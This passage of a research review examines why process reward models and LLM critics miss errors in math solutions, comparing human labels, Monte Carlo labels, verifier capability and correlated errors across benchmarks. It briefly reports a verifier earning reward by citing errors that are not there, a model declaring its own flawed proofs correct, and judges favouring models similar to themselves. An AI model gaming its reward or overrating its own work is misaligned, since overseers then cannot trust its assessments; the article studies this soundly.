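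Such differences in convention can change scores substantially. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier trained on labels from the proof checker Lean, which mark the first unjustified step even where ProcessBench's experts would accept it. The researchers suspect that this difference explains most of their verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they have not tested this. During training, the number of solutions in which the verifier flagged an error earlier than the experts did rose from 158 to 379.

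### What knowing the answer changes

OpenAI's protocol, which gave labellers the correct answer, is also a good reason to doubt the inheritance view. A labeller who sees a probability of 1/6 and knows that the answer is 1/3 can tell that something is wrong, and might look for a count that is off by a factor of two. Someone without the answer could easily read the same count and miss the error. The labels may therefore be better than the judgments of people who don't have the answer.

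The PRM is not given the correct answer, so it has to find the errors without it to predict these labels. When it misses an error, it may be one that its labellers would have caught. This seems likely for the four wrong solutions that OpenAI's verifier accepted, since anyone who knew the correct answers should have rejected at least the last line of each.

The reply has limits, because a labeller can tell from the answer that there is an error but not where it is. Someone who can't find it may label the wrong step as correct and mark only a later step as wrong. The way solutions were chosen for labelling could make this worse. Each round should have taught the PRM to catch errors that it had missed but labellers had found, so later rounds may have contained a growing share of errors that neither the PRM nor the labellers could find.

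Knowing the answer can mislead a labeller when a solution reaches the right result through bad reasoning. The inheritance view is therefore more plausible for these solutions than for ones that end in a wrong answer. It is also more plausible for proofs, which often have no final answer to check.

Zeng and colleagues ran a related test with a language model as the labeller. Their usual prompt included the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. They checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the model's labels on solutions it had called correct, and 70% on solutions it had called flawed. Without the answer and definitions, agreement fell to 7% on the first group but only to 62% on the second. The model had apparently started to reject almost everything, so the extra information mainly prevented false alarms. This result gives little support to the idea that knowing the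 answer mostly helps a labeller find errors, though it is weak evidence about people, and the test removed the answer and the definitions together.

The earlier *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) gave annotators more help by showing them a full reference solution, and they marked the first major mistake. The reference solution should make errors easier to locate. It could also lead annotators to reject valid but unfamiliar methods, which is the bias that Lightman and colleagues wanted to avoid. A verifier trained on the annotators' labels could learn the same bias.

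### What the view predicts

If verifiers learn their blind spots from human labellers, they should miss the same individual errors that people miss. Some overlap would occur anyway, because subtle errors are hard for both people and verifiers to find. The view predicts more overlap than difficulty alone would produce, so a fair test has to compare errors that are about equally hard to find.

A more direct test would be to train the same model on two sets of labels, one from people and one from a source that doesn't share their mistakes. Kamoi and colleagues have built a possible second set. They had language models write formal proofs and logical deductions, then used the programs Z3 and Isabelle to check each step, which produced 40,000 labels without human annotators. They measured how often a verifier scores a correct step above a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. Training on these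 labels raised a small Qwen model's score on ProcessBench from 75.9% to 85.8% and a small Llama model's from 67.4% to 77.3%, so verifiers can improve without human step labels. The inheritance view also predicts that these verifiers will miss different errors from verifiers trained on PRM800K, but an overall score doesn't show which errors a verifier misses.

The view also predicts that a more capable model trained on the same labels will keep the blind spot. The blind spot might even grow if greater ability makes the labellers' mistakes easier to predict. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but those supervisors were small models, not people. Correcting the labels should reduce the blind spot even if the model gets no larger.

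## The view that blind spots come from automatic labels and training data

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers use a program to produce them instead. A verifier trained on these labels may miss an error that no person overlooked, either because the program marked that kind of error as correct or because the training data contained too few examples of it. On this view, blind spots result from how the verifier was built, so changing the labels, the mix of examples or the training method should change the blind spots.

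### How Monte Carlo labelling works

The usual automatic method produces Monte Carlo labels, starting from a problem with a known answer and a model's solution to it. To label a step, the developer cuts the solution off after that step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many continuations reach the known answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team did this with eight continuations per step. The team's "hard" labels marked a step correct if at least one of the eight reached the known answer, and its "soft" labels recorded the share that did.

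Suppose a problem asks how many pencils there are in 12 boxes of 15 plus 40 loose ones. The answer is 220. A solution begins with 12 × 15 = 170, which should be 180. Of eight continuations from this line, three correct the error, two count the boxed pencils another way without using the line, and three add 40 to 170 and answer 210. Five of the eight reach 220, so the hard label is "correct" and the soft label is 0.625. The hard label would still be "correct" if it required a majority of successes. Training a verifier on the hard label teaches it to treat 12 × 15 = 170 as a good step.

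The opposite mistake also happens. If each continuation independently has a chance q of reaching the right answer, the hard rule labels the step correct with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁸

If the model still reaches the right answer one time in five after a wrong step, that step has an 83% chance of being labelled correct. A correct step has a 66% chance of being labelled wrong if the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only one time in twenty. The label therefore depends on the model's ability to finish the problem as well as on whether the step is correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the right training signal for a value model, which predicts future success, but not for a verifier.

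Zhang and colleagues tried every cutoff for labeling a step correct, from one success in eight to seven in eight, and performance got worse as the cutoff rose. The most lenient cutoff worked best even though it accepts the most wrong steps, probably because stricter ones mark too many correct steps as wrong in hard problems.

Changing the model that writes the continuations also changes the labels. In *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model and a Llama model labelled the same 1,000 solutions and gave the same label to only 79% of the steps. They agreed less on longer solutions. *Beyond the First Error* also points out that newer reasoning models, which go back and fix their own mistakes, make the labels noisier. A model that is better at recovering from a wrong step is more likely to get that step labelled correct.

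### What happens when the labels change

Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on four sets of labels and tested them on ProcessBench. The middle columns of the table cover Omni-MATH, the hardest of ProcessBench's four problem sets.

| Source of labels | Training samples | First errors located | Sound solutions passed | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 |
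| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

The two sets of 860,000 samples make the fairest comparison because they contain the same solutions. Replacing the Monte Carlo labels with a language model's verdicts nearly doubled the share of first errors that the verifier located, and it almost eliminated false alarms. Training on the human-labelled set gave even better results with less than a third of the data, but its problems and solutions were different, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

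Both Monte Carlo sets produced weak verifiers. The one trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier public dataset, approved nearly everything, while the one trained on the Qwen team's labels rejected almost half of the sound solutions. On grade-school problems, though, the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels gave the best F1 of the four, 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. That fits the formula above, since a strong model can finish almost any correct start to an easy problem.

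The Qwen team then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the LLM judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data. A verifier trained on this data clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. The team used the same filter for its released verifiers, and the 7-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 73.5. Like discarding disputed human labels, filtering this way leaves in the data any error that both methods overlook.

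### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Monte Carlo labelling can also credit a wrong step when the error doesn't change the final answer, and sampling more continuations can't fix this. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution that needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model gives the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but both round down to 3, which is the correct answer. A continuation could carry the wrong value forward and still succeed, so all eight might well count in the step's favor.

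In a more serious example, the problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model's solution assumes that the quadratic equals 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. It then checks that this quadratic stays within the limits and concludes that 17 is the maximum. The answer is right, but the solution shows only that 17 is possible and doesn't rule out a larger total.

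How common such solutions are depends on the model, the problems and how strict the graders are. Wang and colleagues had people check solutions to 90 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Among the right answers from a small Qwen model, 16.0% had flawed reasoning, compared with 25.9% for a similar model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the answer made the reasoning worse, but the difference could easily be chance, since the percentages correspond to about 4 of 25 solutions and 7 of 27.

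Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found a much higher rate of flawed reasoning behind right answers on harder material. They gave 146 competition problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and had graduate students with competition experience check the working. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but 59 of those had a flaw somewhere in the argument, so only 39.7% of all the solutions had sound reasoning. All 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had flawed reasoning. Guo and colleagues counted guessing from a pattern as an error, whereas Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer, so part of the gap comes from different grading standards.

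If final-answer labels cause a blind spot, it should be worst for solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench. They trained the same Qwen model separately on Math-Shepherd, which has Monte Carlo labels, and on PRM800K, which has human labels. On the Omni-MATH solutions, the Math-Shepherd version located the error in 1.2% of cases and the PRM800K version in 28.2%. The released 7B verifier, trained on filtered labels, located it in 56.0%. This is the best evidence for the construction view, because the view predicts which kind of error verifiers will miss and the gap on that kind is very large.

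Some verifiers also seem to have drifted towards checking answers. Zhang and colleagues found that four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's, gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. A solution's overall score then depends heavily on the line that contains the answer. But when Xu and colleagues deleted all the working and left only the final answer, the scores of a small Skywork PRM changed more than when they deleted the question or half of the steps. That PRM was therefore responding to the working, though not necessarily checking it. When they deleted just the first half of the working and had the PRM choose among 16 solutions, it averaged 65.5% correct, compared with 66.5% for complete solutions and 64.4% without a PRM, so it kept about half of its small benefit.

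### The lean towards acceptance

On PRMBench, ReasonEval-7B correctly judged 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones. For RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, the figures were 95.0% and 13.0%. Both verifiers accept most steps, so explaining which errors they miss requires first explaining why they accept so many.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, point to another possible cause, the mix of correct and incorrect steps in the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, because a failed solution usually contains several good steps before the bad one. Standard training grades the PRM on each step separately. If the PRM can't tell whether a step is right, its best guess is the overall rate, a 73% chance of being correct, so with a 50% cutoff it accepts the step.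 This bias toward accepting steps would appear even if every label were accurate.

This tendency to accept uncertain steps comes partly from the cutoff, and the stricter cutoff that Lightman and colleagues used would reject the same step. But changing the cutoff can't improve a verifier's ability to distinguish right steps from wrong ones.

Agrawal and colleagues changed the training method instead. They showed the PRM pairs of possible next steps that follow the same opening, one right and one wrong, and penalized it according to the gap between the two scores:

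penalty = −ln σ(score of right step − score of wrong step)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.31 if the right step scores one point higher than the wrong one, 0.69 if they tie, and 1.31 if the wrong step scores one point higher. Raising all scores by the same amount doesn't reduce the penalty. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs, and the team expanded them to about 220,000 by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong because they came too early. On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, with no new human labels. However, many of the added "wrong" steps are true statements in the wrong place, and a PRM trained on them might give low scores to solutions that skip ahead.

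Agrawal and colleagues also show why over-acceptance is costly when a verifier picks from many solutions. Suppose it has no false alarms, accepts a fraction α of wrong solutions, and picks at random among those it accepts. If the generator is right with probability p, then however many solutions it writes, the chance of picking a correct one can't rise above

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

For a hard problem with p = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the ceiling is 45%. A verifier that never accepts a wrong solution but rejects 30% of correct ones has no such ceiling, though it needs more attempts to choose from.

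Some PRMs lean the other way and reject too many correct steps. Song and colleagues report that a Skywork PRM correctly judged only 30.1% of correct steps but 79.7% of wrong ones. These figures need some caution because the PRMScore listed with them is 36.2, while the paper's main results give Skywork-PRM-7B 65.1. But Li and colleagues found an even stronger lean on Socratic-PRMBench, with accuracies of 22.7% on correct steps and 93.0% on wrong ones, and Yang and colleagues also found that Skywork's verifier rejected too much.

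Verifiers trained on the same labels can even lean in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues tested the original Math-Shepherd verifier and a new one they trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset. The original accepted 37.6% of correct steps and the new one 99.4%. The starting model, the training settings or the cutoff must account for the difference. This result confirms the construction view's claim that verifiers built differently fail differently, but it also means that nobody can predict a verifier's lean from its labels alone.

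### Late detection

Some verifiers flag an error only after it has affected later steps. Li and colleagues compared where errors occurred in Socratic-PRMBench with where models flagged them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model prompted as a critic, both flagged steps that came after the true errors. Song and colleagues found a related pattern in PRMBench, where Math-Shepherd's and ReasonEval's PRMs caught more errors when they came later in the solution. The proprietary language models they tested did about equally well at every position.

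Monte Carlo labels could produce this pattern. A continuation has much more room to recover from an error in the second line than from one in the last, so the labels are most likely to miss errors near the start. They may turn negative only once the solution can no longer recover.

The evidence doesn't fit this explanation very well. In Li and colleagues' test, Math-Shepherd's verifier, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels, flagged errors too early, while o3-mini, a general model rather than a PRM trained on such labels, flagged them late. The position of an error also varies with its type. In Socratic-PRMBench, the first wrong step comes at step 1.5 on average when the error is in restating the problem, and at step 7.2 when it is in combining earlier results. A grader that is bad at spotting misread problems would therefore seem to flag errors late even if it had no general trouble with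 early steps. Li and colleagues suspect that PRM training data contain plenty of ordinary deductions but too few examples of restating a problem or breaking it into parts. That would also be a fault in how PRMs are built, but Li and colleagues did not count the examples.

### Unfamiliar styles of solution

Most PRMs were trained on short, direct solutions. Reasoning models write much longer ones, with doubts, checks and fresh starts. Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on solutions with right answers, some error-free and some in which the model made a mistake and then corrected it. Math-Shepherd's verifier judged 79% of the error-free solutions correctly but only 27% of the self-corrected ones. Skywork's accuracy fell from 93% to 59%, and Qwen's from 98% to 88%. The added misjudgments appear to be false alarms, so they show that an unfamiliar style can make a verifier less accurate, but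 not that it makes the verifier miss errors.

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested PRMs with seven language models. The PRMs improved the results of ordinary mathematical models but failed to help reasoning models, and sometimes made their results worse. To find out why, they analyzed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features that people can try to interpret. Of the features they linked to reasoning, 80% responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, and not to mathematics. This makes it plausible that the PRM's scores depend partly on appearance. The percentage does not measure how much appearance matters, though, because a feature can respond to punctuation without having much effect on the score. *Causal Reward Adjustment* similarly attributes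 high scores for illogical solutions mainly to misleading features of their content, and uses the same kind of autoencoder to correct the scores.

PRMs sometimes do well on material unlike their training data. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that PRMs trained on mathematics selected computer programs about as well as PRMs built for that task. They also found that PRMs give higher scores to responses with similar underlying patterns. Perhaps a change of subject affects PRMs less than a change in how the solution is written.

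### What the view predicts, and the reply

If blind spots come from automatic labels and training data, verifiers built in different ways should miss different errors. They need not miss the same errors as people, since a Monte Carlo label reflects which errors a model can recover from, and these may have little to do with the errors a person would overlook. Better labels should also shrink the blind spots without a larger model.

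The last prediction has the most support. On solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, verifiers trained from the same starting model went from locating almost no errors to locating more than half as the labels improved. The gain from better labels in *SPARE* (2025), which labels solutions automatically with the help of a reference solution, is weaker evidence. Its verifiers were better than other PRMs at recognizing fully correct solutions to hard, unfamiliar problems, which bears more on false alarms than on misses.

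Verifiers trained on human labels miss errors too, so automatic labels cannot be the only cause of blind spots. OpenAI's 2023 verifier accepted a wrong count and a wrong period, although none of its training labels came from a Monte Carlo procedure. The Qwen model trained on PRM800K failed to locate the first error in 70% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. PRM800K's surplus of correct steps may explain such misses, and Agrawal and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. But almost any miss can be blamed on something in the training data after the fact. An explanation based on training data has little value unless it predicts which errors a verifier will miss, as it does for wrong steps that lead to right answers.

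Blind spots also remain when the automatic labels are cleaner. Li and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as trained on PRM800K, but Zhang and colleagues, who built it, say they used the filtered automatic labels. Despite the filtering, the model accepted 69% of the wrong steps in PRMBench and 57% of those in Socratic-PRMBench. The Qwen team also trained a 72-billion-parameter version. On the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning, it located the error in 64.5% of cases, up from 56.0% for the smaller model. Both models were trained by the same recipe, with the same labelling method, so the improvement must have come from the larger model's greater ability. Even the larger model failed on more than a third of the solutions.

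## The view that verifiers miss what they cannot work out themselves

On this view, verifiers miss some errors because finding them takes more mathematics than the verifiers can do. The remedy is a more capable model or more time to check, since accurate labels and a better mix of examples will not help much. This would explain why the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter verifier located more errors than its 7-billion-parameter one, and why verifiers trained on human labels still miss so many errors in olympiad problems.

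Ability here covers both how much mathematics a model knows and how much work it can do before it has to answer.

### One count, checked two ways

Suppose a solution includes the step "there are 20 − 8 = 12 whole numbers from 8 to 20 inclusive." There are actually 13, because subtracting leaves out one of the endpoints.

A single-pass PRM does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it reads and can't write down intermediate results. The subtraction is right and the sentence looks like many correct ones, so the PRM has to detect the miscount without writing out the count.

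A critic that writes out its checking can list the numbers from 8 to 20, count them one by one, and get 13. It can also test subtraction on a smaller case, where 9 − 8 gives 1 even though there are two numbers from 8 to 9 inclusive. The critic can read what it has already written, so it doesn't have to do the whole count in a single pass.

Writing out a check helps only if it differs from the original reasoning. A critic that writes "20 − 8 = 12, so the step is correct" has rechecked only the subtraction.

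### What ProcessBench found in 2024

Zheng and colleagues published the first large comparison of single-pass PRMs with critics in December 2024. The solutions to be graded came from twelve open models. Three experts with doctoral-level training checked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Even these experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which the PRMs and critics did not get.

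The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of first errors located with the share of sound solutions passed.

| Grader | Kind | Grade school | Omni-MATH (olympiad) | Average, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Critic | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
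| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic, reasoning model | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic, reasoning model | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The reasoning models did much better than the other graders. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini located 74.8% of first errors, compared with 45.2% for GPT-4o. Every grader scored lower on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, but o1-mini's score fell by about an eighth, while that of Skywork's PRM fell by more than two thirds.

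The PRMs' decline may be partly because they were trained on easier problems, such as those in PRM800K, but that can't explain why general critics declined too. Part of the decline may come from the test itself. Flawed olympiad solutions are longer, averaging 8.6 steps against 5.3, which makes the exact first error harder to locate. The experts also agreed less often about where it was.

A comparison within the same results is harder for the ability view to explain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted as a critic, averaged 19.9. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM from the same model, and it averaged 56.5 without writing anything. Being able to write out a check seems to have helped the critic little because it approved almost everything instead of looking for mistakes. It accepted every correct grade-school solution but located only 15.5% of the errors.

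### Training verifiers to write out their checks

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out a check of each step before judging it. They used QwQ-32B-Preview to write checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. They trained several reasoning models on these checks and called the results ThinkPRM. For comparison, they trained the same models as ordinary process reward models, which only score each step, on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels.

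Trained with roughly 1% of the labels, ThinkPRM beat the scoring version by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. When the researchers used each verifier to choose among solutions, ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly on the harder problems, as expected under the ability view. The comparison is somewhat confounded because the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM was trained on checks written by a larger model, and the scoring version was not.

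Reasoning models did much worse before this training. Some repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and others solved the problem themselves without judging the solution they were given. The smallest model gained more than 70 F1 points from the 1,000 training examples. It can hardly have learned much mathematics from so few, so most of its earlier failures must have been failures to carry out the task.

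In *ScalePRM*, by contrast, a PRM that only labels steps scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while a version that writes a reason before each label scored 65.7. Both started from a model without special training in reasoning. The label-only PRM learned from verdicts that a stronger model had reached by checking in writing, so it may have absorbed some of the benefit of written checking. When the researchers used each PRM as the reward for training a solver, the solver averaged 41.1% on three sets of competition problems with the PRM that writes reasons, and 34.0% with the label-only PRM.

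A written check can also be wrong in a way that its verdict hides. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reward that depended on how close its grade was to an expert's:

reward = 1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

A verifier can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by citing an error that isn't there, if its grade is correct. The DeepSeek team therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the verifier's objections were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the reward by that checker's rating. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its grades became no more accurate. Because the second checker was also part of the training, its ratings may overstate the improvement. Still, a verifier's grades alone don't show how often it found the real errors in the proofs it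 marked down.

### Harder mathematics and newer models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps. They marked 42% of the steps wrong, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake or lacked support.

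The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so guessing scores 50. GPT-5 scored 85.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1 and GPT-4.1 24.7. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 14% of the wrong ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 88% and rejected 79%. The weak verifiers' errors were almost entirely wrong steps that they accepted. Pandit and colleagues observe that the models rank roughly in order of how well they solve hard problems, and suggest that a model may need some solving ability to verify.

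Good scores on easier problems did not carry over to harder ones. In locating the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B, a general model, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. This result helps the ability view explain why small trained PRMs beat much larger general models on ProcessBench. Training may teach a PRM to recognize errors at a familiar level of difficulty without enabling it to work out harder ones. Size alone was not enough either, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 35.5 when judging every step, below the 7-billion-parameter one's 42.4.

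Pandit and colleagues also ask whether checking is easier than solving. They had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work, and each usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would score the same on both.

These models date from 2025, so the top scores probably understate what current verifiers can do on olympiad problems. Longer material remains difficult. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested verifiers on records of AI agents carrying out long tasks, and even the strongest general models found the first mistake in only a minority of the records. Those models also flagged too many steps, the opposite of GPT-4.1's failing.

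Another recent result suggests that verifiers don't always use the ability they have. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM trained without step labels, by distilling a language model's own ability to evaluate solutions. On ProcessBench, its F1 was 8 points higher than an LLM judge's on grade-school problems and 14 points higher on one of the olympiad sets. The judge therefore probably missed some errors that better use of the same knowledge would have caught.

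### How much extra checking helps

A verifier can use more computation by reasoning for longer or by checking several times and combining the verdicts. The table shows results for both methods, with step-level scores for *Hard2Verify* and average F1 for ProcessBench. In a "greedy" attempt, the model always picks its most likely next word.

| Verifier | Change in effort | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
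| gpt-oss-120B | Low to high reasoning setting | *Hard2Verify* | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Low to high reasoning setting | *Hard2Verify* | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | One greedy attempt to a vote of eight | ProcessBench | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | One greedy attempt to a vote of eight | ProcessBench | 58.5 | 61.2 |

The gains from longer reasoning are the best evidence for the ability view, because the model, its training and its labels stay the same. If the same model catches an error it had missed once it thinks for longer, the labels can't have made that miss unavoidable. Khalifa and colleagues got a similar result by prompting ThinkPRM to check its own verification again. On 200 Omni-MATH problems, its F1 was then 15 points higher than the scoring PRM's. An untrained judge given the same extra tokens (short pieces of text) got worse after about 16,000.

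The evidence on repeated checking is mixed. QwQ's large gain may come partly from dropping greedy decoding, which can work poorly for reasoning models. When Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote of up to 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B, the score barely changed. Khalifa and colleagues found that repeated checking and longer checking worked about equally well for the same number of tokens, but they measured how well the verifier chose among solutions, not how well it judged steps. In *ScalePRM*, voting improved the training labels. A vote of 16 checks matched the researchers' hand labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

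Majority voting suppresses errors that a verifier finds only occasionally. If a verifier finds a certain error in 30% of its attempts, independently each time, a majority of nine attempts will reject the step only about 10% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. At least one of the nine will find the error 96% of the time, but rejecting a step whenever any attempt flags it also means acting on every false alarm.

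Shao and colleagues work around this by checking a proof many times, using further checks to confirm each objection, and giving the proof a low grade if enough confirmed objections support it. A lone false alarm should fail the confirmation, and a real error can lower the grade even if most checks miss it. For the hardest problems, they stopped refining a proof once it had passed 64 checks. An error that one check in twenty would catch has about a 4% chance of getting through 64 independent checks, but repeated checking doesn't help with an error that the verifier never catches.

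### When the verifier makes the same mistake

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, which is where the ability view is easiest to challenge. A model that subtracts the endpoints to get an inclusive count will do the same when it checks, and get 12 again. Checking for longer fixes slips, but it may only make a verifier more confident in a misconception. If the solver and the verifier learned the same misconception, the second model is no better than the first at catching it.

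Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models checking their own answers, answers from the same model family, and answers from other families. They used 37 open models and nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. The verifier judged whole answers, not steps. Their main measure is how much a solver would gain from resampling until the verifier accepts an answer:

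verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the solver alone. If it accepts 70% of the wrong answers, the gain shrinks to 6 points.

Models gained least from checking their own work and most from checking the work of models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from a solver the more closely its answers resembled their own.

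Self-checking during solving can explain part of this. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 family's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek family's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. A model that checks as it solves has already removed the errors it can find, leaving only those it can't. A second check by the same model will therefore look poor even if the model has no bias towards its own work.

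*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a model that missed errors it clearly had the ability to find. When asked to write a proof and assess it in a single response, the model tended to declare the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The team then based about a quarter of the reward on accurate self-assessment, and the model learned to identify real problems in its own proofs.

Using a different company's model as the verifier helps only partly, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and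 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. When one model graded the others' answers against its own, it overrated weaker models because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a measure that allows for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

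similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% by chance. If they agree on 88%, their similarity, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.36. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability. Nine models, acting as judges without an answer key, gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

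Shared errors limit voting as well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some of the vote's shortfall must come from counting weaker models equally.

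All three studies of shared errors used multiple-choice questions, where models that reason quite differently can pick the same tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also make errors look shared, since accurate models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. A written solution can go wrong in many more ways, and a verifier that sees the working may notice a bad step even if it would have made a similar mistake itself. The studies make it likely that a solver and its verifier share some misses, but they don't measure how often two models accept the same wrong step.

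*Hard2Verify* comes closer, and its result is ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

### Which misses should disappear first

If misses come from a lack of ability, they should become rarer as verifiers get stronger and check for longer, even if nobody improves the labels. They should fall fastest for errors that can be exposed by recounting or substituting, such as the inclusive count above or the wrong period that OpenAI's 2023 verifier accepted. Lu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Verification brought larger gains in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in factual questions, where checking an answer takes mostly the same knowledge as producing it.

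Longer checking should help less with errors that can't be found by recalculating. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier, accepted a proof by cases that leaves out a case. Every calculation in such a proof can be right, so the verifier has to work out the missing case itself. Pandit and colleagues did not sort errors by type when they varied the reasoning effort, so the gains they found don't show whether longer checking helps as much with omissions as with miscounts.

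## Which kinds of error are missed most in tests that sort errors by type

PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench plant errors of known types, so their results can show whether verifiers miss some types more than others and whether different verifiers miss the same types. Results from both benchmarks suggest that omissions are among the hardest errors to catch.

### How PRMBench plants its errors

Song and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite solutions that PRM800K's labellers had marked correct at every step, so that each contained a specified kind of error. The resulting benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. A typical solution has 13 steps, of which two are wrong. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees checked 10% of the problems and approved over 92% of the changes, so up to 8% of the planted errors may be faulty.

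Eight of the nine categories contain errors. In the table, the examples for redundancy and circularity come from PRMBench, and the others are simple illustrations.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | Works out 1.50/1200 = 0.00125, then works it out again |
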